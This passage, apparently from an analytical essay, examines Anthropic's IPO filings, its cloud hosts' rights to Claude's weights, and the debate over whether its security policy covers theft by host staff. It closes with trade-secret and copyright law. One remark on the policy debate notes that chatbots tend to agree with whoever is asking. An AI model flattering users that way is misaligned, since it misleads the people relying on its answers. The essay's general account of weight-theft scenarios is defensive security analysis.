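Anthropic's IPO filing came with 33 exhibits, which Rijo (2026) sorted by type in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom appear in a group of five financing agreements. Another fourteen exhibits are "material contracts", such as two office leases, a credit agreement and a lease of chips. Rijo lists no hosting agreement, no agreement to distribute Claude and no licence to Anthropic's models.

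Clauses on delivering, securing and deleting the weights would normally be in those missing contracts, so they are absent from the filing rather than blacked out. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the agreements it published, including chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity units tied to Amazon's. A financing agreement can contain promises about technology, so one of the five might include a clause about the weights, in the open text or under a redaction.

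These omissions don't show that the hosts' licences are narrow. US rules generally let a company leave out contracts it makes in the ordinary course of business, unless it depends heavily on them, as it would on a contract to sell most of its products. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Three cloud companies shared those sales, so Anthropic could argue that no single contract covered most of its business.

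A prospectus must also describe a company's dealings with its largest shareholders, but that rule did not require disclosure here either. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Adding it Up* that the rule counts only voting shares, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. Google's parent, Alphabet, discloses even less, calling Anthropic only "a private company" in its 2026 filings.

### What is known about the hosts' rights to Claude

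The best evidence of these terms comes from the UK's competition authority, which reported in 2024 that Amazon had a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in Amazon's services. It mentioned no such licence for Google. When Amazon first invested in 2023, the companies said more vaguely that Amazon and its customers would get preferred access to Anthropic's technology, according to Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic*. That could mean getting new models early or getting features that other clouds' customers lacked, and Amazon would not need to read the weights for either.

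In late 2024 Amazon doubled its investment to $8 billion. *AI Power Couple Recommits*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, asked whether the deal gave Amazon special access to Anthropic's models for distillation or research. Rijo's list does not include the kind of contract that would answer this question.

When a customer buys Claude through a cloud account, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on a confidential draft of the filing, calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, or $351 million on sales of about $2.16 billion.

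Until April 2026, Microsoft kept most of what it earned from selling access to OpenAI's models and paid OpenAI 20 percent, much as a manufacturer pays a royalty on a patent. Amazon and Google instead earn a commission on their sales of Claude, which suggests that they hold a right to serve it and not much more. This isn't conclusive, because Amazon separately licenses Claude for use inside its own services, and the price of that licence is not public.

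The cloud companies' share of sales may have grown since then. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue, 48 percent of it through the three clouds, and its fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion. If all of that increase went to the cloud companies, they kept roughly 35 cents of each dollar of sales made through them. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic has other sales partners.

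### Investments and shares without votes

Press reports of the filing disagree about how much Amazon has invested. Mint gives $13 billion, with an option to invest another $20 billion. The Hindustan Times gives about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion still to come. Both pairs add up to $33 billion. In April 2026 Amazon added $5 billion to its earlier $8 billion and said it might invest another $20 billion over time, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). It seems to have paid in $5 billion of that $20 billion since, which would explain the Hindustan Times figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) also gives $18 billion, a figure it takes from Amazon's quarterly report.

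In April 2026 Google committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, with $10 billion due immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. By October it had invested about $23 billion and had $20 billion left to provide. It also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, any such purchase would reduce the remaining $20 billion by the same amount. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares, so about $10 billion should be left.

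The table gives the position after the share sale, based on press reports of Anthropic's filings.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested so far | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Still committed, on conditions | Up to $15 billion | About $10 billion |
| Share of the company | 14.6 percent | 13.4 percent |
| Votes | None | None |
| Anthropic's minimum spending with the host | $110 billion | $121.3 billion |
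| Period of that spending | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 |

Amazon and Google both hold Class N shares. According to the registration statement, these carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. They generally become voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic's seven founders control one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. An independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. Amazon has no board seat and no right to send an observer, according to Mint.

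Microsoft won new rights to OpenAI's models in 2025 partly because it could veto OpenAI's restructuring. Amazon and Google can't use their shares in Anthropic the same way, although a financing agreement could give even an investor without voting rights a say over particular decisions.

Amazon also holds notes, a form of debt that it can convert into shares. It can convert them only while its stake stays at or below 12 percent, unless it waives that limit. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* quotes an amended filing that says Amazon "has elected not to waive" it. Full conversion would have given Amazon 23.6 percent of Anthropic. Google has a similar limit of 14.99 percent, which it can also waive, so these limits do little to protect Anthropic from either investor.

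Amazon's 14.6 percent stake appears to exceed the 12 percent limit, probably because the two percentages use different totals. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 percent of the roughly 13.3 billion that exist. The Hindustan Times's figures imply a total of almost 17 billion when they include shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to noteholders. Amazon holds just under 12 percent of that total.

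### Bargaining power without a licence

A host can put pressure on a developer even if it has no right to the developer's models. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years "regardless of actual usage". It must pay any shortfall and can't cancel unless Amazon commits a material breach (a serious violation of the contract). Anthropic's minimum for Google was $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion in an amended version a few days later.

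Suppose that by 2031 Anthropic has spent $60 billion with Amazon and suspects that Amazon's engineers have been studying Claude's weights. If Anthropic moves all its work elsewhere, it still owes Amazon $50 billion for computers it doesn't use. To avoid paying, it has to prove a material breach. Whether misusing the weights would count as one is not public, since the promise not to misuse them may be in a different contract from the promise to buy computing. The evidence would also be on Amazon's machines, though a developer that runs its own key service at least has its own record of which machines received a key and what software they reported running.

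Anthropic has some protection because it pays only as the cloud companies deliver capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. But late delivery can hurt Anthropic more than Amazon, because a company with more demand than it can serve loses sales while it waits for new machines. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic's statement in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment".

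In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies might put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". Amazon, for example, had agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

The conditions on the investments add to this pressure. Amazon will pay its remaining $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity, and Amazon supplies much of that capacity. Google can tie its later payments to Anthropic's revenue, and Google's salespeople sell Claude. Either host could therefore make a target harder to reach by delivering chips slowly or promoting Claude less. The contracts may forbid this or adjust the targets for delays that the host causes. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't judge how close it is to missing one.

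At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60 percent of it. Anthropic warned that disputes or delays could hurt its cash flow. The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic acknowledged that they might gain insight into its operations that could help their competing products.

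A host could use this power to weaken the protection of the weights. Suppose Anthropic asks Amazon to install a new generation of servers with key release under Anthropic's control, and Amazon replies, perhaps truthfully, that the extra work will delay them by four months. Amazon has no right to readable weights in this example, but Anthropic would have to turn customers away during the delay, so it may accept ordinary servers instead. The weights would then be exposed to Amazon, and no licence would mention the exposure.

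The price Amazon paid for Anthropic shares in April 2026 may reflect this kind of bargaining power. Amazon invested at a valuation of $350 billion, though other investors had offered to buy at more than $800 billion. The lower figure matches Anthropic's valuation in its February funding round, before the new money was added. Anthropic expanded its computing deal with Amazon at the same time, so the discount on the shares was probably part of what it paid for the computing. The two companies may also have agreed on the February price before the higher offers arrived.

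Amazon would have a lot to lose from a serious conflict with Anthropic. Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is more than twice what Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years. If customers learned that Amazon had copied Claude's weights, the value of those holdings could fall by more than Amazon gained from the copy. But small pressures can benefit Amazon's cloud business without noticeably harming Anthropic.

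Anthropic has tried to avoid relying on any one supplier. It runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPU chips, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD, and has built software to distribute work among them. It has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX. But Anthropic says that moving its work between providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming", and the minimum payments make leaving even more expensive.

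In the long run, Anthropic wants to depend less on companies that compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will supply the buildings, power and data centre staff, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* puts the payments under one five-year lease at $125.2 billion. Anthropic could then presumably control all the software on the machines, including the layer that a cloud company normally controls. The data centre staff could still touch the hardware, but they would work for a company that doesn't build rival models. That removes one motive for copying the weights, though someone could still steal them to sell.

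### Who runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds

Claude's weights are on the hosts' machines both to serve the hosts' customers and for Anthropic's own computing. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of its models. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it used more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google* reported that Anthropic had arranged in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. The hosts' data centers therefore probably also contain unfinished models and models that Anthropic has chosen not to sell.

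For this work, Anthropic rents the machines and runs its own software on them. The host owns the hardware, but nothing public suggests that its staff operate the models. Anthropic can decide how to encrypt the weights and who holds the keys, as far as the hardware allows.

Amazon Bedrock works differently, because AWS's own team runs the models in accounts that the developer can't enter. AWS says it also copies the developer's training software into those accounts, so the team has the technical means to adapt a model as well as run it. AWS may need this to offer customers versions trained on their own data. But Amazon's known licence covers using Claude in its services, not making new models from it.

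AWS's description applies to Bedrock in general, and its contract with Anthropic may contain special terms for Claude. The description also doesn't specify whether the weights in those accounts are encrypted with a key that the developer controls. If they aren't, Amazon has a usable copy of every Claude model on Bedrock, whether or not a contract gives it the right to hold one.

Such a copy would matter most if the two companies fell out. Anthropic could withdraw Amazon's permission to sell Claude, but unless it controlled the keys, it would have to rely on Amazon to delete the weights. Amazon would have a strong reason to delay, since more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock in April 2026.

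Anthropic's accounting does not contradict AWS's description, because it does not show that Anthropic's own engineers run Claude on Bedrock. Reuters reports that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through the clouds as its own revenue because it sets the prices, delivers the service and contracts directly with the customers. OpenAI has complained to investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue. The accounting rules are about which company is responsible to the customer for the service, and a company can be responsible for a service that someone else runs.

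Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, but customers buy it through Amazon, so Amazon can earn money from selling Claude without running it. Bedrock, however, hides customers' prompts from Anthropic, and a bank might well prefer to show its questions to Amazon instead. An enclave could in principle hide the prompts from Anthropic and the weights from Amazon.

Google sells Claude through the platform it used to call Vertex AI. The UK authority's decision and the press accounts of Anthropic's filing mention these sales but not who operates the models. If Google's staff run Claude in accounts Anthropic can't enter, Google is in much the same position as Amazon with Bedrock. If Anthropic runs Claude on machines it rents from Google, it can keep the encryption keys. In both cases Google owns the buildings, and where Claude runs on TPUs Google also designed the chips, so Anthropic has to trust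 Google's hardware to enforce the encryption.

### Microsoft as Anthropic's third host

Microsoft became a host for Anthropic in November 2025. Nolan reported that the two companies signed a cloud computing deal and that Microsoft committed to invest $5 billion at about that time. By October 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Microsoft also bought more shares when Anthropic went public.

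Anthropic itself runs Claude for Microsoft Foundry's customers, partly on Microsoft's infrastructure and partly on its own. But Anthropic gets much of its computing from other companies, so a question that a customer sends to Claude through Microsoft might be processed in a data center owned by Amazon or Google. Microsoft would then be selling a model whose weights never reach its machines.

The table compares the services through which the three companies' customers can buy Claude.

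| Service | Who runs Claude | Whose hardware | Can Anthropic reach the running model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS's Bedrock team | Amazon's | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Unclear | Presumably yes |
| Google's platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Unclear | Probably Google's | Unclear |
| Foundry, on Microsoft's infrastructure | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Presumably yes |
| Foundry, on Anthropic's infrastructure | Anthropic | Anthropic's or rented from others | Yes |

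Microsoft's licence from OpenAI runs through 2032 and covers the weights. But as far as is publicly known, Anthropic has given Microsoft only the right to distribute Claude. The distribution contract is secret, so it could include more, such as a promise to keep Claude available for a minimum period.

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 came with a licence to OpenAI's technology, but the $5 billion it offered Anthropic in November 2025 is not known to have included one. OpenAI at the time needed a company to pay for and build its computers, and it accepted Microsoft as its exclusive supplier. Anthropic already had Amazon and Google as backers when Microsoft made its offer, and NVIDIA committed $10 billion at about the same time. With several backers to choose from, Anthropic had much less reason to grant a licence to its models. Microsoft may also not have pressed for one,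 since it already had OpenAI's models to build on and mainly needed Claude for customers who asked for it.

If OpenAI and Anthropic each withdrew a model, Microsoft could argue that its licence still covered OpenAI's, and if it had a readable copy, it could keep serving that model to customers during the dispute. Claude would become unavailable on Foundry as soon as Anthropic switched it off.

For the same reason, Anthropic has more freedom than OpenAI to encrypt its weights on Azure. If Anthropic keeps the keys to itself, Microsoft loses nothing that it is publicly known to be entitled to, as long as Claude remains available. If OpenAI did the same to the copies that Microsoft uses for its own service, Microsoft could object that OpenAI was interfering with its licence, so OpenAI would have to negotiate first. This difference would remain even if both models ran in the same building and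 the same Microsoft technicians maintained them.

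## Anthropic's security commitments and the staff of its hosts

Apart from its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic publicly promises to protect Claude's weights under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that sets stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In November 2025 a critic claimed that Anthropic was breaking the policy because its hosts could take the weights if they chose to. One Anthropic employee answered that the company protected the weights as well at its hosts as anywhere else, and another said that the policy did not cover this kind of theft.

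### What the policy covered in May 2025

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, though it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The previous level defended the weights against opportunistic theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes ASL-3 as suitable for defending against "sophisticated non-state attackers".

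Version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, committed Anthropic to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed were activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model would not make these groups meaningfully more dangerous.

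A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrowed the promise. It defined a "sophisticated" insider as one who has standing access to "systems that process model weights", or can request temporary access, and excluded theft by such people from ASL-3. The only insiders the standard covered were "basic" ones, who have no such access. Anthropic made this change, which it called minor, on 14 May, about a week before it activated ASL-3. Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the list of revisions in Anthropic (2026).

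The policy also dealt briefly with hosts. Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, had to check that major contracts, including deployment partnerships, were consistent with it. The same officer interpreted the policy, so Anthropic itself decided what its commitments required.

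### The case against Anthropic

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety. On the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them.

He began with the list of attackers, which includes corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He thought the exclusion of about ten highly capable groups did not cover these teams, because they would not need unknown software flaws to attack machines that their own company owns. Also, if Amazon and Google counted as such groups, so would far more than ten other organisations.

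Next he argued that the weights are stored in many ordinary data centres, because the cloud companies offer Claude in so many regions. Offering Claude in a region doesn't prove that the weights are there, since a cloud company can send requests to another region. The inference is fairly safe for Amazon, which keeps an account for each model provider in each region. It is weaker for Microsoft, because Anthropic serves some of Foundry's customers from its own infrastructure.

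Habryka added that a host's espionage team, if backed by a senior executive, would have almost unlimited physical access to these machines. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect a new server's setup so that the weights arrived on a machine it controlled. He doubted that Anthropic had cameras in the buildings or logs that the host could not tamper with.

Finally, he claimed that a competent team with physical access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty. He cited the white paper on confidential inference that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The paper recommends many protections that data centres do not normally have, and Habryka inferred that Anthropic's hosts lacked them too. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a company can recommend measures that it already uses.

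Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. He wanted to know whether the policy could be taken literally. He did not call the arrangement reckless, and he wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May revision on sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

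Clinton's public reply suggests that the weights are safe at the hosts. The later reply offers a different defence, suggesting that Anthropic never promised to protect the weights from some of the people there.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, openly argued the second point. He said Habryka's scenario was out of scope because people with authorised access at a host are insiders in the usual sense of the word, and he cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka replied that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. Claude and Google's Gemini also agreed with him when he asked them, though chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking.

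They also disagreed about what kind of access makes an insider "sophisticated". Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to *systems* that process weights, which a technician has by maintaining the servers. He estimated that the definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included hosts, whereas readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked colleagues why the footnote was worded differently, but still did not know.

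The table applies each reading to four people at a host who try to steal the weights on their company's orders.

| Person at the host | "Insider" means Anthropic's own people | Host staff included, judged by access to the machines | Host staff included, judged by authorised access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer authorised to load the weights | Covered by ASL-3 | Excluded | Excluded |
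| Technician who maintains the servers | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Executive who can order staff to open a machine | Covered | Probably excluded | Covered, unless authorised |
| Salesperson with no access | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Karnofsky's clarification therefore weakened his defence. If the exclusion covers only authorised people, Anthropic had still promised to keep out the technicians and most of the executives, as Habryka pointed out. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite hard to get the weights out, but said he was not personally confident of this.

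Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote is on the phrase "internal employees", and few readers would describe an Amazon technician as an internal employee of Anthropic. One commenter searched RAND's report on securing model weights, which the policy cites as guidance, and found that it almost always discusses insider threats in terms of employees.

Karnofsky has a better case on the purpose of the standard. He was mainly worried about terrorists, acting alone or in small groups, and having a copy of Claude would not lead Amazon to build a biological weapon. But most companies with an espionage team would not build one either, and Anthropic still put those teams on the list. It may have feared that a thief would pass the weights on or fail to guard them.

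### Trust by contract

Karnofsky's reading makes the security promise depend on the hosting contract. Suppose the contract authorises 40 of a host's engineers to load Claude's weights, and an amendment later raises this to 400. The policy then protects the weights from 360 fewer people, although Anthropic hasn't changed it. An outside criminal could also take over any of the 400 engineers' accounts, which is a common way to break into a company. For this reason, one commenter doubted that Anthropic could exclude many insiders from the threats its policy covers and still be highly protected against organised crime.

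There are good reasons to treat authorised people differently. They are hard to defend against, and Karnofsky noted that a company has its own interest in keeping the group small and carefully vetted. The second reason applies well to Anthropic's employees, whom Anthropic hires and can dismiss, but less well to Amazon's, because Amazon selects them and sells competing models.

A contract gives the host something to lose if its staff misuse their access. But it can't physically stop them, and anyone planning a theft has already decided to go beyond what they are authorised to do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this view in their white paper. They assume that the developer, the host and the user each regard the others as possible attackers, and one benefit they list is that a developer can deploy a model at a cloud company without sharing it. Anthropic also warned investors in its 2026 prospectus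 about what the cloud companies might learn about its operations.

A signed contract alone therefore seems too little reason for Anthropic to treat a host as a trusted party. The public evidence doesn't settle the separate question of whether Anthropic broke its promise. Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, which falls short of a guarantee, and outsiders don't know how it protects the weights at each host.

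The one hint about the contracts in Karnofsky's remarks is that some of the partners' staff may have authorised access to the weights. He said that people outside Anthropic who met his definition would be outnumbered by those inside, and that he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had such access. Habryka took this to mean that some did, which surprised him. Karnofsky never said so outright, but it would fit Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's own team runs the models.

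### Whether a host could do it, and would

Another commenter objected that Habryka had confused physical access to a server with the ability to read its data. The commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System, in which NCC Group had found no gaps in the protection against Amazon's own operators. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success.

They were partly talking about different attackers. Nitro is meant to stop a technician acting alone or an executive who demands a password, whereas a project with Amazon's backing could try to change Nitro itself. Such a project would need more people and leave more traces than Habryka's phrase "without too much difficulty" suggests. If Anthropic held the decryption keys, redirecting a new server to another machine would not be enough, because that machine would still have to prove it was running approved software.

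Some commenters found the idea of a host stealing weights absurd. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told Habryka on Twitter that such a theft would almost certainly be a felony, and that the damage to Microsoft's market value would far exceed any benefit. Habryka agreed that it was unlikely. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, a fraud by a large company that also had much to lose.

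Habryka then described a situation in which the theft might look attractive. In it, 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude's weights raises its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points, and the risk of discovery is below 10 percent. The expected gain is 3 percent of Microsoft's value, so at a 10 percent risk of discovery, the theft pays only if getting caught would cost Microsoft less than 30 percent of its value. Habryka invented these numbers for illustration, and they leave out prison sentences, which executives may care about more than the share price. Amazon and Google would also damage their own large stakes in Anthropic by stealing the weights.

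The low probability of an attack doesn't resolve Habryka's complaint, because Anthropic had promised protection against certain kinds of attackers, whether or not they were likely to attack. But it suggests that Anthropic could have added an exception for its hosts to the policy, as Habryka recommended, without much embarrassment.

### Confidential inference at the hosts

Encryption that kept the weights from the hosts would have made much of the dispute unnecessary. When it published the white paper in June 2025, Anthropic said it was working on a similar system of its own. Its core is a small program called the loader, which runs in a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts the weights, passes them to the AI chip and returns encrypted results. The server's other software has no access to the decrypted weights, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. The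 loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it.

This design would do a lot against an intruder in Anthropic's server software or a single disloyal engineer, but less against the host. Anthropic explained that the methods for sharing encrypted memory between a server and its AI chips were not yet well established, and that in the meantime "we'll rely on our compute providers" for the security of the buildings and the hypervisor. The hypervisor also separates the loader's virtual machine from everything else on the server. Anthropic's statement supports Habryka better than the white paper does, because it describes the company's own plans and names two layers of protection that Anthropic would leave to the host.

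Another difficulty is that Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip. NVIDIA's H100 can keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip, but Google's TPUs could not do this in October 2025, according to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A developer can connect an ordinary chip to a protected processor, but the weights then travel unencrypted between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic admit that this approach "is not airtight".

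Neither the announcement nor the white paper identifies a deployment of the system. Anthropic called its work an early sketch and said it was too soon to predict what features would result. A year later, *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on a competing design, described the white paper as a high-level overview "without a deployable implementation". Clinton refused to discuss partnerships, so Anthropic may have built more than it has announced. But customers and the public have no stated basis for assuming that encryption hides Claude's weights from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

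For especially dangerous models, the white paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server has to decrypt the weights. This would be awkward for a model with millions of users, because its servers restart all the time. It could suit a model that Anthropic gives to only a few customers, where a host's request for the key at an odd hour would stand out.

### The policy since February 2026

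Karnofsky told Habryka that he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise this part. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. These include "a number of noteworthy security controls", whose details may change. Anthropic is promising to keep its safeguards at least as strong as before. That promise helps little if the safeguards were never strong enough to keep out a host.

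Anthropic's recommendations are stricter. For models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends security roughly at SL4, the second-highest of RAND's five levels. For automated research, it also wants developers to guard against malicious insiders, including their own chief executive. TheZvi welcomed both ideas in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But the passage on insiders covers a developer's employees and contractors and doesn't mention a cloud host's staff.

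Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies that are bound by one "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". This remark is about competitors, but Anthropic's hosts Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, so such a regime would presumably include them. Anthropic would then trust its hosts because of enforced, industry-wide rules, which are a stronger basis for trust than a private contract.

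Outsiders may also get a better chance to check who can access the weights. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, and since April 2026 the independent trust that can appoint most of its directors has been able to request external reviews of the reports. A reviewer could ask how many of a host's employees are authorised to access the weights, and who holds the keys. The public might not see the answers, because Anthropic says it will redact sensitive details about the organisations it works with.

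## What trade secret, copyright and insolvency law add

If a host misuses a developer's weights, or the developer goes bankrupt, the outcome depends on general law as well as the contract between them. The value of a licence depends on the developer's rights. In the US, a developer probably has no copyright in its weights, but it can protect them as trade secrets. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's model weights is therefore best understood as OpenAI's consent to the use of its secrets within agreed limits. The licence to the code that runs the models is more conventional, because programmers wrote that code and copyright probably covers it.

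### Copyright in weights

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues against copyright in model weights. US copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the data and methods for training a model, an algorithm sets each of the billions of numbers that make up its weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure that turns a model's inputs into outputs.

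A developer could answer that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights in any form. Their reply is persuasive, but a developer could still claim authorship through its choice of data, algorithms and parameters. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether those choices are enough.

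The same paper considers whether weights are a compressed copy of the training data. If they are, some of the rights in them would belong to the writers and artists whose work is in the data. Developers are unlikely to argue in court that weights are such a copy, because people who sue them for copyright infringement make the same argument.

More recent official statements point against copyright in weights, but only by analogy, because they concern what models produce. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, the US Copyright Office thinks that even detailed prompts don't make a user the author of a model's output. The Office also declined to recommend a new right for works without a human author. The guide concludes that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright or patents, and that by mid-2026 no US decision had squarely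 established copyright in them.

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* also argues that EU copyright probably does not cover weights, but suggests that the EU's separate database right might. Only companies and individuals based in the EU can hold that right. This probably excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, unless a European subsidiary made the necessary investment.

Copyright would help a developer most after a leak, because it binds people who never signed a contract. When unofficial copies of Meta's Llama model appeared online in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to the sites hosting them. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests.

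Whether copyright protects weights also matters if a host breaks the encryption. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, so it may not apply to an enclave that contains only weights. A developer has a better claim if the enclave also contains its inference code.

### Weights as a trade secret

Trade secret law is a better fit. The US definition, in section 1839 of GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers all kinds of technical information, however it is stored. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others don't know it and can't easily discover it. Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets similar conditions. These definitions are broad, so while the weights are secret, The Leaflet's opinion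 piece *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* seems too pessimistic in treating contract drafting as their last real line of defence. The Chambers guide lists weights among the candidates for trade secret protection, though it cites no ruling on them.

Giving weights to a host in confidence does not by itself end trade secret protection. Under the US statute, a person can misappropriate a secret by using it without consent after acquiring it under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. EU law likewise forbids using a secret in breach of a contractual duty to limit its use. Neither rule would make sense if sharing a secret with a partner ended its protection. A host allowed only to serve a model could therefore break trade secret law by training its own model from the weights, even though it received them lawfully. If the contract allows the host to build on the model, the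 developer has consented and has no such claim.

The US definition of a trade secret's "owner" includes someone who rightfully holds a licence to the secret, so a licensed host might count as an owner. The host's security could then matter too, because the statute requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A thief's lawyers could argue that careless storage at the host had weakened the legal protection, even if the developer guarded its own copies well.

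The measures used to protect a trade secret do not have to be perfect. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, guidance for criminal juries from the federal appeals court that covers California, says prosecutors do not have to prove that nobody ever disclosed the secret. Lawyers usually recommend combining contracts, staff rules and technical controls such as encryption.

Encryption can help the developer's case even against a host with some rights to the model. Suppose a contract lets 25 of a host's engineers fine-tune Heron, the model from the earlier examples, for the host's office software, but a researcher at the host uses the weights to start a competing model. The developer can have a stronger case if it released the decryption key only to an approved fine-tuning program than if it put readable weights in storage that the whole company could open.

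The first developer will face the argument that it did little to protect the weights, or that it implicitly agreed to wider use. The second can show that the researcher had to get around a barrier, which makes it hard to argue that the developer implicitly consented. EU courts must also consider the developer's protective measures when they decide whether to grant an injunction. A developer that has promised readable weights can still ask for access limited to named users, access logs and a ban on other uses.

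Trade secret law leaves a host some lawful ways to learn from a model. The US statute allows reverse engineering, and EU law allows people to study a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to. A host that distils a model from answers it lawfully obtained might therefore not break trade secret law, so the developer needs a contract that forbids it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce terms that stop customers from using a model to compete, but they were writing about standard terms for the public. A limit that two large companies negotiated through their lawyers should be easier to defend, though competition law could still be a problem.

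### What a court can do after misuse

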